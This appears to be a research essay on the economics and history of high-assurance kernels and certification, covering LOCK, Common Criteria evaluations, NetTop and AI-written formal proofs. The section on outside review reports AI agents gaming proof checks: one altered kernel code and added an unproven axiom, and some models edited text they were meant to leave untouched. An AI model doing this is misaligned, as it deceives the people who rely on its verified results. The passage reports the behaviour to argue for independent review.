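premium per unit = fixed assurance cost ÷ units sold

What belongs in the fixed cost depends on the vendor. A company that develops a separate high-assurance product, as Digital did with the VAX kernel, has to recover the whole development. A company that would have written the kernel anyway has to recover only the evidence and the evaluation. At an assumed $150 an hour, LOCK's 211,391 hours come to $31.7 million and its evidence to $6.6 million. (The actual program cost about $23 million in the prices of the time.)

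| Units sold | Premium to repay all software work | Premium to repay the evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $1,057,000 | $221,000 |
| 1,000 | $31,700 | $6,620 |
| 100,000 | $317 | $66 |
| 1,000,000 | $32 | $7 |

Honeywell sold about thirty units of SCOMP. At that volume, each customer would have to pay a premium of around a million dollars, which is plausible for a defense agency and hardly anyone else. At a million units, the premium would be less than many people pay for antivirus software. If buyers would pay at most $100 extra, the vendor would need to sell 317,000 copies to recover the full cost, or 66,000 to recover the cost of the evidence alone.

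High cost therefore explains little unless we also know the number of buyers. The formula also leaves out interest, upkeep and the customers lost to a higher price, which all raise the break-even point. If one customer pays the whole cost, as the Pentagon did for BLACKER and a large AI developer might, the vendor doesn't need other sales to recover it.

Honeywell forecast that an A1 rating would increase sales by at most 5%, which on 30 sales is one or two more machines. Formal work on LOCK's scale would have cost $5.6 million. A B3 rating also required some of this work, such as a formal model of the policy, but one or two sales could not have paid for the rest of the work.

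A mass-market company has more sales over which to spread the cost of high assurance, but it also has far more code to verify. At seL4's $362 per line, verifying a hypothetical operating system of ten million lines would cost $3.6 billion, or $3,620 a copy if it sold a million copies. A vendor could get the low premium in the table only by first reducing its trusted computing base to LOCK's size or smaller, which would mean redesigning a product that customers were already buying.

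Gligor and his colleagues propose that the vendor verify just a few isolated components, and they argue that even a small market would repay the cost. Let *C* be the one-time cost of verification and *R* the yearly cost of breaches to one customer. If verification lowers the chance of a breach by a fraction *ε*, then *m* customers using the software for *n* years save a total of *ε* × *R* × *m* × *n*, and verification pays off once that total exceeds *C*. In their example, the vendor verifies three components of up to 72,500 lines each at $40 per line, so *C* is $8.7 million. They also put *R* at $8.7 million, for three breaches a year. From an industry survey, they infer at most 1,994 open weaknesses per product. Removing three of them gives an *ε* of about 0.15%, so 332 customers using the software for two years would repay the cost.

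The arithmetic is right, but the $40 comes from the cheapest system listed, and at seL4's rate the vendor would need nine times as many customers. Each of the 332 customers would also have to pay about $26,000 for a 0.15% reduction in risk. No customer could observe such a small change, and attackers could exploit the remaining 1,991 weaknesses instead. Customers may refuse to pay even if the purchase would save them money on average, which is Faigin's point about invisible assurance.

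### Proofs written by AI

Proof used to require people few companies could hire. Smith noted that members of LOCK's assurance team generally needed a graduate degree and unusual mathematical aptitude, and that experienced leaders were very rare. He could not estimate what this shortage cost. AI systems have now largely ended it, and most of that change came in 2026.

In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that existing language models could not prove a representative theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker. By July, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, researchers were giving whole lemmas to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, and letting it decide how to write the complete proof.

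In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) at MIT then used Claude Code to verify the entire kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like system written for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof applies to the compiled binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also covers interrupts, power failures and several processor cores, whereas the verified version of seL4 runs on one core. During the work they found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program.

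The work took 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or about 45 cents per line of kernel code, not counting the rent of several machines. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, totaling about 160,000 words. If both had worked full time on weekdays at $150 an hour, their labor would come to roughly $175,000, or $26 per line. That is about a fourteenth of seL4's cost per line, for a proof that in some respects goes deeper.

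The length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle. The xv6 proof is 1.6 million lines long, and conventional tools generated about a fifth of them. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists other long formal works produced with AI, including a 986,000-line collection on economics written by language models.

Other results from 2026 point the same way, though they concern smaller programs:

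- *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote and verified a collection of security software for machines without an operating system. It puts the fall in the cost of assurance at roughly 20 to 40 times.
- In *Vero* (2026), agents had to build and prove whole software repositories. The most capable configuration completed 27 of them for $2,865, or $106 each. Weaker configurations cost less to run but $182 to $464 per completed repository.
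- *SpecAgent* (2026) reports drafting formal specifications for under $1 per program in about 28 minutes. For comparison, it cites a verified parser for security certificates that took five months of manual work.

If the 20-to-40-fold saving applied to LOCK, its evidence would cost between $166,000 and $331,000, which a vendor could recover from 1,000 customers at $166 to $331 each. That total cost is almost exactly GAO's range for an EAL4 evaluation, so the laboratory's fee, which was tiny compared with the old cost of evidence, would be about as large as the new one. The saving may not carry over in full to a kernel of LOCK's size, and a vendor would still have to build the product, although agents can do some of that too.

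Changes to a verified product also take less work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. For the 25 updates they could measure, the median was 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the programmers had changed what the code did.

### Specifications, hardware and outside review

A proof checker confirms that a program meets its specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want. *The Prover Is the Judge* gives examples of defects that proof did not catch, including an encoder that worked for only one of its possible settings. Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly missed a similar problem. Late in the project, they asked an agent whether everything was finished, and it told them that the theorem about surviving crashes was vacuous because it assumed that the disk returned to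 its factory contents at every restart. The agents had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

The agents were good at filling in proofs but poor at choosing concepts for stating them. For the file system, they reasoned about individual disk blocks until the researchers made them define files and directories. Several times an agent added lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to discard the work and state the problem more precisely. If LOCK's specification hours divided in the same proportion as its formal text, people spent about 8,400 hours on the specifications themselves, which would cost $1.3 million at $150 an hour. AI may reduce this part of the cost least.

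The xv6 proof does not cover non-interference, the isolation that a separation kernel exists to provide. The seL4 proofs do, except for timing channels such as the shared cache that worried Rushby. So the MIT result is strong evidence about the cost of proving a kernel correct, but weaker evidence about the cost of proving separation.

A proof also depends on a mathematical model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official model of the RISC-V processor design and found a bug in it. One core could revive an entry that another core had just deleted from the memory-mapping tables that keep programs apart. They wrote their own models of shared memory, the disk and other devices. When they ran 77 test cases on an emulator and other reference implementations, they found 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, but their disk model carried out requests strictly in order, while the emulated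 disk could reorder them. Makers of commercial processors would have to supply models at least this detailed, and every new chip needs checking against its model.

AI-written proofs also give outside reviewers new things to check. When one agent could not complete an xv6 proof because of a bug in the kernel, it altered the code and added an axiom, an assumption that the checker accepts without proof. In *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026), language models repaired broken proofs, and the proof checker accepted 144 of the repairs. In six of those, the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. This never happened when the model could edit only the body of the proof, and it succeeded almost as often, in 29 of 36 attempts rather than 31. A buyer who receives a proof from a vendor still needs somebody independent to confirm what it proves. *AI with Authority, from Application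 to Silicon* says that generative AI "has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them".

Machine-checked proof can shorten this review considerably. A reviewer can accept the xv6 result without reading the proof's 1.6 million lines, provided they accept the checker, the roughly 4,600 lines of definitions on which the main theorem rests, and the RISC-V model of some 21,000 lines. Vendors get little credit for such a proof under the Common Criteria. Potts and colleagues point out that even EAL7 requires formal proof only down to a low-level design, with an informal link to the source code. A vendor that has spent a few hundred thousand dollars proving its binary correct must still pay a laboratory to examine the rest of the required evidence.

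## Evaluations that take years and lapse when the product changes

A laboratory's examination takes time, and computer makers release new hardware while it goes on. According to the delay explanation, buyers turned away from high-assurance products because the products were already out of date by the time they were certified. Long projects are usually expensive, but delay is a separate obstacle from cost because a buyer who can pay for everything can still end up with an old product. The Pentagon, for instance, paid for BLACKER from the start and still waited about five years for its evaluation.

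### From a frozen version to a certificate

The evaluation cycle starts when the vendor freezes the product version. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor writes a security target, which lists the exact software and hardware and the security claims that the laboratory will check. Any improvements the engineers make after that belong to a later version.

Next, the vendor writes the evidence, such as design documents and test plans. Laboratory officials told GAO that this took about six months on average before testing could begin. *Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (Larsen, Burton and colleagues, 2006), a study for the Defense Department, found that vendors produced little of this material in their normal work and often had to revise it to satisfy the evaluators. Some of the rewriting was unnecessary, because laboratories frequently insisted on a particular format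 although the Common Criteria prescribe only the content.

The laboratory then examines the product, while government validators review its results in stages. NIAP officials told GAO that nearly every product had software flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Each fix can mean repeating earlier steps. Smith recalls that when LOCK's developers made corrections, they updated all the affected documents and repeated their analyses to check that nothing else had broken. A vendor in a hurry could instead withdraw the flawed feature from the evaluation, which left buyers with an uncertified feature.

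More money from vendors would not have sped up every step. NIAP lost about ten validators in fiscal year 2005, and each replacement typically needed 12 to 24 months of training. By February 2006, the program had 142 products in evaluation, and five to seven more were arriving each month.

The National Computer Security Center tried to save time under the Orange Book by overlapping evaluation with development. Chokhani (1992) describes how two or three evaluators visited the vendor, ideally while it was still planning the product, and three to five then advised its engineers as they designed and built it. Five to eight evaluators carried out the detailed analysis, ideally starting after the vendor had frozen the design. A review board then had to agree before the formal evaluation could begin. Even on this ideal schedule, the formal evaluation started only after the product had passed its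 alpha or beta tests, when a vendor not seeking a rating could have been preparing to ship.

### How long evaluations took

GAO's sample evaluations at EAL4 took 9 to 25 months, according to the chart Smith reproduces. The wait could feel longer to vendors, who counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate, whereas laboratories counted from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. Daniel Kent, who managed systems engineering for Cisco's US federal sales, thought the process should take six months at most. In Route Fifty's *GAO: Common Criteria is not common enough* (2006), he warned that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved.

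Of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 told GAO that the versions on the official list were not the most current. Larsen and colleagues, who interviewed vendors and officials as well as users, heard more complaints about cost than about time. Interviewees raised excessive cost in 14 interviews and said evaluation took too long in 9, while in 3 they called the time acceptable.

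Unusually complete dates are available for INTEGRITY-178B, a high-assurance separation kernel that Green Hills Software sells mainly for aircraft. Green Hills Software (2005) announced the start of the evaluation, and NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) records its completion. The later dates come from the certificate database sec-certs (*Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*) and from the second *Validation Report* and NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for a newer version.

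| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2005 | Green Hills selects a laboratory and the evaluation begins |
| August 2005 | NIAP accepts the evaluation plan |
| April 2008 | The laboratory completes the evaluation |
| September 2008 | The certificate takes effect |
| July 2009 | NIAP extends it to a circuit board for the Joint Strike Fighter |
| September 2010 | The laboratory completes its evaluation of a newer version |
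| January 2011 | NIAP issues a certificate for the newer version |

The first evaluation took three years, and the certificate came five months later, even though Green Hills was well prepared. Green Hills Software (2008) says that its engineers began work on demanding assurance standards in 1999. In 2002 the company earned its first avionics certification at Level A, the level for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, so the laboratory could draw on existing evidence.

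The evaluators spent some of the three years working out how to evaluate such a product, because the SKPP contained requirements for which no agreed method existed. The edition of the profile they applied dates from June 2007, more than two years after they started. A second vendor might have finished sooner, but Green Hills says that no other operating system ever earned an SKPP certificate, so there is no second certification to compare.

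### One version on one card

The 2008 certificate covers one version of INTEGRITY-178B on one model of circuit card with one processor, the PowerPC 750CXe. A separation kernel relies on the processor to block forbidden memory accesses, so evidence about the kernel means little without evidence about the chip. INTEGRITY-178B also has one layer of code specific to the processor and another specific to the card, and moving it to a new machine means changing at least one of them.

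Covert channels also vary from chip to chip. NIAP assumed in its evaluation that if any remained, the buyer would have enough assurance about the programs on the machine to outweigh the risk of their using those channels. A buyer who planned to run hostile code in a partition, as in Rushby's encryption device, could not rely on that assumption.

NIAP found that the product technically did not meet any EAL, because the SKPP replaced many standard assurance requirements with its own. The 2011 certificate nevertheless lists its assurance level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness".

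Certificates for ordinary software are just as specific. The official list, Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024), shows one certificate for Microsoft's SQL Server 2019 at EAL2+ for version 15.0.4033.1 and another, issued 18 months later, at EAL4+ for version 15.0.4178.1. A certificate may also count for less abroad. Other member countries need only treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as equivalent to EAL2, unless it follows a protection profile that the members developed together. A vendor whose foreign customers want a higher level recognized may need another evaluation.

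When the product changes, the vendor can submit the whole new version or ask NIAP to validate only the changes. Larsen and colleagues found that the standard packages for EAL1 to EAL7 did not include validation of changes alone, so evaluators normally treated each release as a new product. The SKPP was an exception because it required a maintenance plan. NIAP added the Joint Strike Fighter board to the certificate eleven months after issuing it, even though the board had a different processor and its own version of the kernel. The work may have begun earlier, but the vendor evidently did not need another three years.

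GEMSOS also had a maintenance plan. Aesec, which sells GEMSOS, says the NSA evaluated the plan at class A1 and that it provided a "recipe for rapid evaluatable updates". An approved plan is weaker evidence than a dated update, but both products are evidence that a change doesn't always have to restart the full cycle. AI could further shorten the vendor's part of that cycle, as it did for updates to the xv6 proof.

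### Hardware that changes every two years

Suppose a computer maker replaces its hardware every 24 months, and a kernel vendor starts a 36-month evaluation on the day the first generation goes on sale. When the certificate arrives in month 36, it covers the kernel on a three-year-old design that the maker replaced a year earlier. If the vendor then evaluates the kernel on the second generation, that certificate arrives in month 72, when the fourth generation goes on sale.

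A vendor with unlimited money could start an evaluation for every hardware generation. Buyers would get a new certificate every two years, but each would still arrive 12 months after the maker had replaced the hardware it covered. If evaluation takes *E* months and hardware stays current for *H* months, a certificate covers current hardware for *H* − *E* months, or never if *E* is longer than *H*.

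| Evaluation | Length | Result with a 24-month hardware cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest EAL4 in GAO's range | 9 months | Covers current hardware for 15 months |
| Slowest EAL4 in GAO's range | 25 months | Arrives 1 month after replacement |
| INTEGRITY-178B | 36 months | Arrives 12 months after replacement |
| BLACKER | About 60 months | Arrives about 36 months after replacement |

The 24-month hardware cycle is an assumption, and buyers keep aircraft computers much longer. A vendor can also start an evaluation before the hardware goes on sale, as one that GAO visited did with its own product. But to finish a three-year evaluation within the hardware's 24 months on sale, the kernel vendor would need the finished hardware design more than a year before the sale date. Maintaining an existing evaluation looks more promising, since an update that took eleven months would cover current hardware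 for the remaining thirteen months of the cycle.

### The Standard Mail Guard

The Standard Mail Guard's small developer could not afford to risk an A1 evaluation, and the product became outdated without completing one. Military sites and the Defense Information Systems Agency accredited it anyway, after outside testing that Smith describes as extensive. The first guard went into operation in 1994, seven years after work on LOCK began.

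By then LOCK was tied to old hardware, the Motorola 68020 processor on computers from a small vendor that Smith believed had left the business by 2001. The software was hard to port to newer machines, and the NSA did not want to repeat the project with more portable code. Smith thinks the agency turned to SELinux, which adds mandatory access controls to Linux, and gave up on formal assurance. He had heard that some guards were still in military command centers around 2007.

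These customers wanted the guard and were willing to accept it without a rating, so a faster evaluation would not have saved it. It needed software that could be ported to new machines and someone to pay for renewing the evidence after each port. Engineering was therefore partly responsible for the delay, since a vendor whose kernel depends closely on one machine falls behind even when it isn't waiting for an evaluator.

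### Whether a certified kernel needs patches

An old certificate would matter less if the product never needed fixing. Schell argues in *Cyber Defense Triad for Where Security Matters* (2016) that finding and patching holes can never make a system secure, because the defender must find nearly all of them, while an attacker needs only one. He wants developers to start with a kernel that outsiders can verify. At a 2013 conference panel, he said a properly evaluated system should never require security patches, and gave BLACKER and the evaluated version of Multics as examples.

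Smith, who was there, had no information about BLACKER. But he had used Multics systems, and they "were indeed fixed and improved over time". Schell and a couple of NSA veterans said that at least one Multics machine at the agency had run for 20 years without being patched. Smith wrote in his notes that nobody had substantiated the implication that it stayed secure.

The two accounts are compatible. Smith does not say that the fixes he saw closed security holes, or that they were made to the evaluated version. An unpatched machine may have had no flaws, or nobody may have looked for them. Multics is an odd example for Schell, because it had only a B2 rating, and the Orange Book allowed for a few flaws even at A1. In a later talk, Schell (2020) makes the narrower and more plausible claim that there were no security patches "for kernel in years of use" at class A1. Programs running on top of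 the kernel could still need patches, and so could the kernel when it moves to a new processor. Schell recommends the Orange Book's maintenance program for verifying the kernel again without repeating the full investment.

Two vendors had a similar argument in 2020, when Aviation Today asked them about the SKPP. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, a German company, said that to its knowledge nobody had maintained an SKPP certificate since NIAP withdrew the profile nine years earlier, a withdrawal partly due to the maintenance issue. He said any vulnerabilities discovered since then therefore remained in the certified products. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills called this "technically correct" but irrelevant. He said that INTEGRITY-178 had no entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, and that Green Hills added features and dealt with new threats for its customers. He said it also supplied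 current SKPP-level evidence for programs that needed the highest assurance.

Both men were defending a product. SYSGO sells PikeOS, a rival kernel, and promoted its practice of continually renewing certificates with Germany's information security agency. Green Hills had the only SKPP certificate to advertise. Jastroch named no flaw in INTEGRITY-178. But an empty catalog is limited reassurance, because it records only flaws that somebody has reported, and few independent researchers can obtain and test the product.

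They agreed that the certified version had not changed while customers moved on to newer ones, which is the point that matters most for the market. A large defense program can ask Green Hills for the current evidence and pay experts to read it. A bank or hospital that relied on the public certificate would be relying on a version from years earlier.

### Certificates that expire

Common Criteria certificates used to remain valid until somebody withdrew them. Since June 2019, internationally recognized certificates have been valid for five years by default, after which they move to an archive unless the vendor has obtained an extension. An extension adds five years and requires the product to pass a reassessment against the latest attacks.

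The five-year rule comes from the standard's international management, which explained it in the CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021). The period is only administrative. Technically, a certificate is valid only at the moment of issue, because nobody can predict how attacks will develop. Eurosmart, a European industry body, described the same limitation in *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) and expected Europe to introduce continuous monitoring of certified products.

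If renewing a five-year certificate took another three-year evaluation, the vendor would have to start that evaluation two years after receiving the certificate. Some American certificates on the 2024 list last only two years, so a three-year renewal would have to start a year before the first certificate was issued. High-assurance vendors therefore need a quick way to reassess their products, whether or not the products have changed.

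Some products do keep up with evaluation at high assurance levels. Samsung Electronics received five certificates at EAL5+ or EAL6+ within twelve days in May 2024, mostly for families of small security chips. A chip maker can presumably reuse much of its evidence from one model to the next. Fox-IT's data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction, earned EAL4+ in 2020 and EAL7+ in 2023 under the same model numbers. A product with one narrow job can stay unchanged long enough for evaluators to finish, while a kernel for general-purpose servers has to change to support every new processor.

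## Missing applications, drivers and support

A certified kernel is of little use to an office that depends on Windows, a particular printer and support staff who know both, even if the kernel runs on the newest processor. According to the ecosystem explanation, high-assurance products failed to spread because they lacked the programs, device drivers, development tools and trained administrators that buyers already relied on. If this is right, sales should rise once somebody supplies the missing pieces at a modest cost. The NSA's NetTop project, begun in 1999, came close to testing this by running ordinary copies of Windows in separate virtual machines on an ordinary PC.

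### Few users, few developers

A software company will adapt a program to a new platform if it expects sales to repay the work. Suppose the work costs $100,000. Honeywell sold fewer than thirty SCOMP systems, so even if every SCOMP customer had bought the program, its developer would have needed a profit of more than $3,300 per copy. On a platform with a million users, a profit of $10 from one user in a hundred would be enough. A small platform therefore gets few programs, which discourages new customers and keeps the platform small. In his 2007 slides, Rushby suggested writing the standards for MILS components first, to give suppliers time to develop products.

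Buyers in the 1990s seem to have put applications first. Meushaw and Simard, in *NetTop Eight Years Later*, recall that in 1999 buyers could choose either Windows, which had the applications but weak security, or one of several very secure systems that did less and worked poorly with other products. Even the national security community chose commercial systems, despite "numerous assessments of its negative impact on security". People tried running Microsoft applications on more secure operating systems such as Trusted Solaris, but the results were too slow and awkward to use. The complaints about the VAX kernel's missing Ethernet support were similar.

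Writing new programs for a separation kernel was expensive too. *Separation Kernel*, a project summary from the formal-methods company Galois, calls both the unit cost and the cost of developing applications "prohibitive". Galois built a free Linux-based environment in which developers could write and demonstrate a program before choosing a kernel to run it on. They could put off the expense until they knew the program worked, and kernel vendors would have to compete for their business. Galois gave the high cost as the reason for a government-funded project and published no figures, so this is an experienced contractor's judgment rather than a measurement.

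The judgment is plausible, because building a system on seL4 involves work that writing an ordinary Windows program does not. DornerWorks, a contractor that builds such systems, says its engineers' tasks include working out which components a particular machine needs, tracking the configurations of several virtual machines, and making sure the configuration files agree with the software. It has worked on a tool for NASA to reduce this effort.

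### Where to put a driver

A driver is a program that controls a device such as a disk or network card. Most operating systems run drivers inside the kernel with access to all of memory. If a separation kernel does the same, a faulty driver can break the separation between partitions, so every driver becomes part of the trusted computing base and needs the same evidence as the kernel.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Real-time software providers zero-in on safety-critical issues* puts the cost of certifying a MILS kernel at $1,000 per line, compared with $60 to $80 under the avionics safety standard. At $1,000 per line, certifying a 10,000-line driver would cost $10 million. Certifying the kernel itself might cost about $4 million, since Rushby's *MILS and the Central Role of Policy Architecture In High Assurance Security* (2008) gives the size of a MILS separation kernel as 4,000 lines.

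The designer can instead give the driver its own partition. If only one other partition uses the device, the driver may not need verification, as long as the hardware stops the device from writing directly to other partitions' memory. But partitions usually share a disk, a screen and a network card. A driver that handles both Secret and Top Secret files could mix them up, so the designer has to verify it or encrypt the files before they reach it.

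*The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong et al., 2008) describes a workstation of this kind. Windows or Linux would run in partitions limited to one classification level, while the shared file system, console and network software would each have a trusted partition. Processors could by then switch partitions tens or hundreds of thousands of times per second, so the design no longer had to be slow. But developers still had to write and verify each trusted partition. AI developers face a similar choice over the software for their accelerator chips.

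Vendors can also borrow drivers from Linux. Lynx includes a small version of Linux with its separation kernel products, so customers can use Linux file systems, network protocols and drivers from inside a virtual machine. The company had planned from the start to support Linux programs. Kingman (2005), in *Separation kernel runs Linux in "ultrasecure" partition*, reported that its kernel, LynxSecure, would run them in partitions and that the company had designed it for EAL7. Three years later, Brown (2008), in *Linux-friendly MILS kernel rev'd*, still described LynxSecure as a product for aerospace, government and defense. Linux compatibility evidently had not been enough to make the company aim at a wider market, although some customers outside those fields may have bought LynxSecure.

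### The market for MILS components

The MILS plan for ready-made components offered a possible solution to this shortage. In Aviation Today (2006), Jahn Luke, who managed the Air Force Research Laboratory's MILS software project, defended choosing software components over hardware ones by asking whether the market was big enough to pay for repeated hardware upgrades.

Rushby's 2008 slides describe a "MILS business model" in which the Department of Defense would support the writing of a protection profile for each kind of component, and vendors would then create a market in products that met the profiles. The table compares the progress he reported in July 2008 with the plans in DeLong's *MILS Initiatives Within The Open Group* (2015).

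| Component | Profile in July 2008 | Profile in January 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation kernel | Finished | To be adapted from the 2007 profile |
| Communication between partitions | Nearly finished | Not on the list |
| Network | Under way | To be adapted from earlier drafts |
| Console | Under way | To be adapted from earlier drafts |
| File system | Under way | Still to be developed |

Companies did invest in the idea. In 2005 Objective Interface Systems launched PCSexpress, software for secure communication between MILS systems, designed for certification at EAL7 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Objective Interface unveils highly secure communications software*, 2005). According to *ORBexpress Evaluated Under Common Criteria* (Drake, 2009), the company's ORBexpress was the first communications middleware (software that programs use to exchange messages) to go through a Common Criteria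 evaluation. The evaluation was for the F-35 fighter, so this component too went to a defense program.

Around 2010, DeLong, in *An Evaluation and Certification Scheme for MILS*, named five vendors and six large contractors that had invested in MILS, and wrote that the coalition was still trying to establish a market. He partly blamed the evaluation system. Vendors would have to persuade each country's evaluators separately, which he thought was unlikely to succeed. Some authorities also approved whole systems without requiring evaluated components, so a vendor that had paid for an evaluation gained little from it. DeLong wanted The Open Group, an industry standards body, to run its own scheme.

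By 2015 he was also calling for a standard programming interface. A program written for one vendor's interface can be sold only to that vendor's customers, which divides a small market into even smaller ones. In *MILS Architectural Approach Supporting Trustworthiness of the IIoT Solutions* (2024), DeLong and Rudina still call a competitive marketplace an objective and expect common components to appear. DeLong had promoted the idea for more than a decade and had good reason to announce a success, so the broad market he wanted had probably not developed.

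*Compositional architectures and certifications in certMILS* describes smaller-scale reuse of a certified component in pilot systems for a subway, a smart electricity grid and a railway. These were demonstrations in a research project, each with an industrial partner to do the integration. They are evidence that reuse is technically possible, but provide little evidence about whether enough customers would pay for it.

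### How NetTop worked

In the summer of 1999 the NSA's advisory board warned that commercial technology had taken over the government's most sensitive systems. The board thought the government was too small a customer to make vendors improve their security. It gave the agency's researchers a year to find a safe way of using commercial products. Robert Meushaw and Don Simard, the inventors of NetTop, demonstrated a prototype on July 13, 2000, two months early.

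NSA's *Tech Trend Notes* (2000) describes the prototype, which ran on a laptop with a 500 MHz processor and 384 MB of memory. Linux ran on the hardware, and VMware's virtualization software ran on Linux. It provided three virtual machines connected in a row:

- The user worked in an unmodified copy of Windows NT.
- A second machine encrypted everything that Windows sent.
- A third filtered the traffic to and from the Internet.

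A malicious program that took over Windows still could not bypass the encryption, as in Rushby's encryption device. The next version added another Windows machine for ordinary Internet use. Each virtual machine held data of only one classification, so none of them needed multilevel software. Users noticed only a slight loss of speed if the computer had enough memory.

NetTop also avoided most of the driver problem. An earlier project, Neptune, had studied virtual machine software that ran directly on the hardware, but its developers would have had to keep up with every change in PC hardware. NetTop instead ran VMware on Linux and left that work to Linux's developers. The trusted computing base therefore included both Linux and VMware and was much larger than a separation kernel. The researchers admitted that NetTop was too complex for the failure analysis the NSA normally required. As a partial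 substitute, they added a tiny separate computer that kept checking whether the encryption machine was responding and cut the Internet connection if it wasn't.

NetTop's developers hoped to improve its assurance later by replacing the host operating system, and they discussed moving it to the products of several high-assurance operating system vendors. The move would have let those products run Windows applications. According to Meushaw and Simard, the talks failed over concerns about the effect on the vendors' own products. If other vendors reacted the same way, the vendors' own business decisions caused some of the shortage of applications.

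### Two evaluations

For the first evaluation, seven NSA analysts spent ten weeks trying to break the isolation between virtual machines. They had full control of one machine and could write any program to attack the others or the host. They crashed a virtual machine, but the host and the other machines kept running. They found no flaw serious enough to stop the project.

The next evaluation looked at attacks over a network. In the summer of 2001, fifteen interns from a program for network security specialists worked on it for twelve weeks under an experienced evaluator. NetTop now ran on the NSA's SELinux and connected two virtual machines to two different networks. Some interns expected to find "holes big enough to drive a truck through", but the host was so tightly restricted that they had to ask for looser settings to start their attacks. They suggested improvements but found nothing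 that would stop the project either. Most thought NetTop could separate neighboring levels such as Secret and Top Secret, but they were reluctant to recommend it for a computer that also connected to unclassified networks.

If everyone worked full time, the two evaluations of NetTop took 250 person-weeks, or about 10,000 hours. That is less than a quarter of the 44,163 hours that LOCK's developers spent on assurance evidence, though it excludes the NSA's later evaluation of a modified version of NetTop. NetTop's assurance took less work partly because it was limited. The analysts attacked a finished system for a few months, and nobody tried to prove that Linux or VMware was correct.

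### Central Command

NSA managers met on September 10, 2001 to decide what to do with NetTop and could not agree. After the next day's attacks, US Central Command in Tampa, Florida, led the military response with a large coalition. Its staff needed access to many separate networks, and the extra computers this required were using up its space and electricity. An NSA representative who visited thought NetTop could replace several of these computers.

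The researchers suddenly had to turn a prototype into a product. They rebuilt the interface to look like Windows and added support for two monitors and six networks. Each virtual machine ran Central Command's standard set of Windows software, so users had their usual applications. Meushaw and Simard report that the users liked the technology.

The support staff liked it much less. The NSA had not arranged round-the-clock support at the start, and NetTop handled central auditing and remote configuration poorly. Once, when Windows crashed in a single virtual machine, an experienced operator pressed the computer's reset button out of habit, which restarted all the virtual machines and left a messy cleanup. Most of the difficulties had nothing to do with the basic design, but they gave NetTop a bad reputation in its first important deployment. Meushaw and Simard regret not winning over the support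 groups or finding a senior advocate at the command.

A product can run all the right applications and still lack other parts of its ecosystem, such as suitable management tools. Central Command's administrators had tools and habits for managing separate PCs, but these did not suit NetTop, which combined several PCs in one machine.

The evaluation slowed once the military emergency eased. More than 18 months passed before the NSA formally decided how customers could use NetTop, and the whole process took over three and a half years. The agency approved it only for separating Top Secret and Secret networks. Intelligence agencies then required another accreditation under rules not written for computers running several operating systems at once. The accrediting officials usually consulted one another before deciding, so the researchers had to explain virtualization to each new group.

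### The licenses to HP and Trusted Computer Solutions

The researchers wanted companies to sell NetTop to the public, so that a large commercial market would lower the price and the government could buy the same product cheaply. The NSA applied for a patent, trademarked the name and looked for companies to license the technology.

It began talks with Compaq's federal division, which became part of Hewlett-Packard (HP) in a merger. HP signed a license in November 2002, nearly two years after the talks began. Trusted Computer Solutions, a smaller company with experience in government security, followed after about two more years of negotiation. Its version let intelligence workers replace several PCs with one simple terminal, and was being evaluated at EAL4 by late 2005 (LinuxDevices' *Linux thin-client server OS undergoes EAL4 evaluation, pilot testing* (2005)).

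HP's sales grew steadily, but the NSA bought little because it had outsourced its computer support and NetTop did not fit the contract. Route Fifty's *NSA develops cross-domain for the masses* (2007) reported that agencies could use the two products for Top Secret data in secure buildings where everyone had a high clearance. For Secret data and below, they could view information from different networks under limited conditions but not move it between them. Officials expected broader approval by the end of the year and thought it could add many thousands of systems.

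By 2008, intelligence agencies were using several thousand NetTop systems every day, perhaps a hundred times as many systems as Honeywell sold of SCOMP. This gives the ecosystem explanation some support, because government users who had avoided A1 systems accepted a separation product that ran Windows. But NetTop also used much cheaper hardware and had the backing of the NSA and a wartime customer, so one can't attribute the whole difference to applications.

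NetTop had not found widespread use outside the government, and many similar products stayed within the same small group of customers. Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues wrote in *vCDS* (2021) that defense and intelligence agencies still had almost exclusive control over systems for connecting networks of different classifications. These systems were expensive, and engineers had to redesign them for each environment. Daughety and his colleagues were proposing a replacement, so they had reason to stress these faults.

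### Weak demand or weak marketing

NetTop ran unmodified Windows software on ordinary computers but still lacked commercial customers, which is some evidence against missing applications being the main obstacle. Its evaluations also cost far less than formal proof. The long wait for accreditation does not directly explain the lack of customers either, because a bank or a law firm would not have needed the NSA's permission to use NetTop.

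Commercial buyers may hardly have known about NetTop. Washington Technology's *Virtual vaults* (2002) reported that the NSA was looking for integrators to build it into systems for other government agencies. Both licensees sold to defense and intelligence customers and earned their money mainly from services. They had little reason to lower the price for a mass market they did not expect. Meushaw and Simard concede that they cannot tell whether the commercial market failed to appear "because of lack of user interest or because of inadequate marketing".

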